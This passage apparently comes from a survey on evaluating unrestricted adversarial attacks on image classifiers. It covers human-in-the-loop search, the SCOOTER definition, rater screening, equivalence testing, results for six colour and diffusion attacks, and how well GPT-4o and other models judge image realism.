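*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that uses a person's judgment at every step. A program makes a batch of altered copies of an image and blacks out those that the network still classifies correctly. The person picks the remaining copies that look closest to the original, and the program makes the next batch more like them. The method doesn't need a numerical measure of distance between images because the person judges how similar they are.

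The search succeeded on 73.3% of images against digit classifiers trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.1, compared with 10% for a simple one-step attack. This comparison favours the search because its changes could be any size, while the one-step attack's changes were limited to 0.1.

The person also only picks the closest copy from each set, and that copy may still be bad, so someone has to decide separately whether the final image is acceptable. The process is also laborious. One version showed four copies at a time and took 180 rounds for a single image. A test of 1,000 images would need 180,000 choices, or about 350 hours at seven seconds each, and the researchers would have to repeat it for every new model.

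### SCOOTER's definition

Generating images automatically and having people rate a sample of them afterwards takes far less labour. However, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found in *SCOOTER* that many papers on unrestricted attacks include no human ratings, and that those with ratings usually omit basic safeguards. They propose a definition and a standard procedure for testing it.

Their definition starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker changes x into x′ by a method that no pixel norm limits. The new image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

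1. **The meaning survives.** The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
2. **The attack works.** The model gives x′ a different label.
3. **The change is imperceptible.** People's average rating of how modified x′ looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for original images.

Because the definition requires an original, it excludes images that a generator makes from scratch, such as those of Song and colleagues.

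The third condition compares the altered image with the dataset it came from, not with an ideal natural photograph. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low in resolution, and some people would call them odd even before an attack. An altered image with the same flaws shouldn't fail because of them. The definition also works for cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, where nothing looks like a photograph. The drawback is that if half the originals look edited, an attack can pass with images that look edited too.

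### Screening the raters

Participants must first read the digits in five colour-blindness plates without a mistake, since many of the attacks change colours. They then see six pairs of pictures and must find the edited picture in at least five of them. Someone who guessed would pass this second check about 11% of the time.

In the main study, each person rates a random selection of 50 original and 50 attacked images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images serve as attention checks, of which three are badly corrupted and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The study excludes anyone who fails two of these checks. Fazlija and colleagues invited about 600 people to their six main experiments and kept the ratings of 346.

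These participants were unusually alert because the instructions told them what kinds of editing to look for and half of the main images were attacked. Their ratings show whether people who suspect editing will still accept an altered picture, which is a harder test than most viewers would apply.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Even if the average ratings for original and attacked images show no statistically significant difference, the attack may still be perceptible, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

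Suppose original images score 0.5 points higher than attacked ones in a small study, with a standard error of 0.3. The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, so the attacked images might score the same as the originals or a full point lower. Researchers who wanted to report "no significant difference" could do so by asking fewer people.

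The opposite can happen in a very large study. A difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01 is highly statistically significant, but it hardly matters on a scale from −2 to +2.

SCOOTER therefore uses an *equivalence test*, which puts the burden of proof on the attacker. The starting assumption is that the two averages differ by more than 0.2, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is about 0.01 to 0.99 in the small study, so the attack fails, and about 0.03 to 0.07 in the large study, so the attack passes. Even if the two averages were identical, the standard error would have to be below about 0.12 for an attack to pass.

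Fazlija and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.2 by repeatedly drawing 50 participants at random from their first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the average rating of the original images was 0.92, and it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 depending on whom they drew. A tolerance of 0.2 therefore covers the variation from the choice of raters. It is a sensible starting point, but nobody has shown that viewers would become suspicious at a gap of 0.2.

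### Six attacks, six failures

Fazlija and colleagues tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. They ran each attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and people rated only the attacked images that fooled it. The last column gives the share of attacked images that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated as modified.

| Attack | Type | Fooled the network | Rating of attacked images | Rating of originals | Gap | GPT-4o said "modified" |
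|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

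All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The gaps are more than five times the tolerance and the p-values are about 1, so the differences are clearly real, although failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists. A seventh attack, designed to fool networks it had no access to, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.01. It fooled the ResNet-50 on only 108 images.

More sophisticated attacks didn't always look better. SemanticAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, but it had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. The most successful attack against the network, Natural Color Fool, was also the most obvious to people.

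cAdv comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, whose own viewers preferred the attacked pictures more than 40% of the time. Several things could explain the worse result here. The SCOOTER participants were looking for edits, and the network was trained to resist small changes, which may have forced the attacks to make larger ones. The same attacks might look more convincing against an ordinary network.

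These images may still be valid for an attacker who only has to preserve the content. The participants rated only signs of editing and never named the object, so the study doesn't test SCOOTER's first condition. A lizard with red patches, for example, is still a lizard. ACA's images are more doubtful, because Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

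Automatic measures of image quality were a poor substitute for the raters. Fazlija and colleagues combined eight such measures into one ranking, which put Natural Color Fool first. The most promising single measure, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with people's ratings of individual images.

### Models as judges

GPT-4o did better than the quality measures. It rated 95.8% of the original photographs as real and detected about nine in ten images from four of the attacks. It was much worse at detecting the two attacks with the smallest gaps, and it gave AdvPP's images an average rating of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. But its average for the originals was +1.81, so comparing averages would have detected AdvPP too. GPT-4o was therefore useful for screening whole attacks, but it would have missed about 70% of AdvPP's images if it had judged them one at a time.

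GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better judges. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and little of it concerns adversarial images directly:

- *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attack that adds haze to satellite pictures. On one attacked picture, AI models split 19 to 18 on whether the haze was artificial, while 21 of 30 people said that it was. A difference this large could easily be chance with so few votes, and nobody rated a picture with real haze for comparison.
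- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had three language models classify why pictures with added weather effects had failed. All three agreed in 97.4% of cases on whether the fault was a lack of realism, and in 88.6% on whether the meaning had changed. But they were reading another model's descriptions of the pictures, and models can agree with each other and still disagree with people.
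- *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work, used a model to label the contents of pictures. In four of five experiments, it agreed with individual people about as often as they agreed with each other. Yet one of the study's effects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points with the model's labels and was no longer significant.

The *DifFRACT* result is a reason not to rely on average agreement. A judge that is right 90% of the time can still change a conclusion if its errors are all in the same direction. As with any detector, an attacker who knows which model is the judge can exploit those errors.

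### What human judgement costs

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, while GPT-4o could rate all 2,966 images for about $4.90. Most research groups can afford the human study, but it gives only an average for the attack, not a verdict on each image. For Natural Color Fool, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 attacked images, fewer than two ratings per image. Having five people judge each of those images, as Song and colleagues did with their digits, would take about three times as many ratings.

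Human standards also shift between experiments. All the experiments drew their original photographs from the same collection, but the average rating of those photographs was 1.03 in the Natural Color Fool experiment and 0.59 in the AdvPP experiment, a difference of more than twice SCOOTER's tolerance. The participants were different, but the attacked images probably had more effect on the ratings. When the attacks were subtle, participants became less sure about the originals and took longer over each picture. An attacked image's rating therefore means little without the rating of the originals from the same session, and comparisons between studies are unreliable.

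Researchers can reduce this problem by including the same real and attacked reference images in every study to see whether a new panel is stricter than the last. They can also publish the images and individual ratings, as Fazlija and colleagues did, so that others can check the analysis and test new models on the accepted images. Those tests don't show how a new model would do against new attacks, since those attacks will produce images that nobody has rated.

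A model can sensibly discard the obvious failures, leaving people to judge the rest and a random sample of what the model discarded. People should make the final decision on any image that counts against a classifier. If attackers find no such image, how much that result shows depends on how hard they tried, so the report should state how many people attacked the classifier, for how long, and with what methods.
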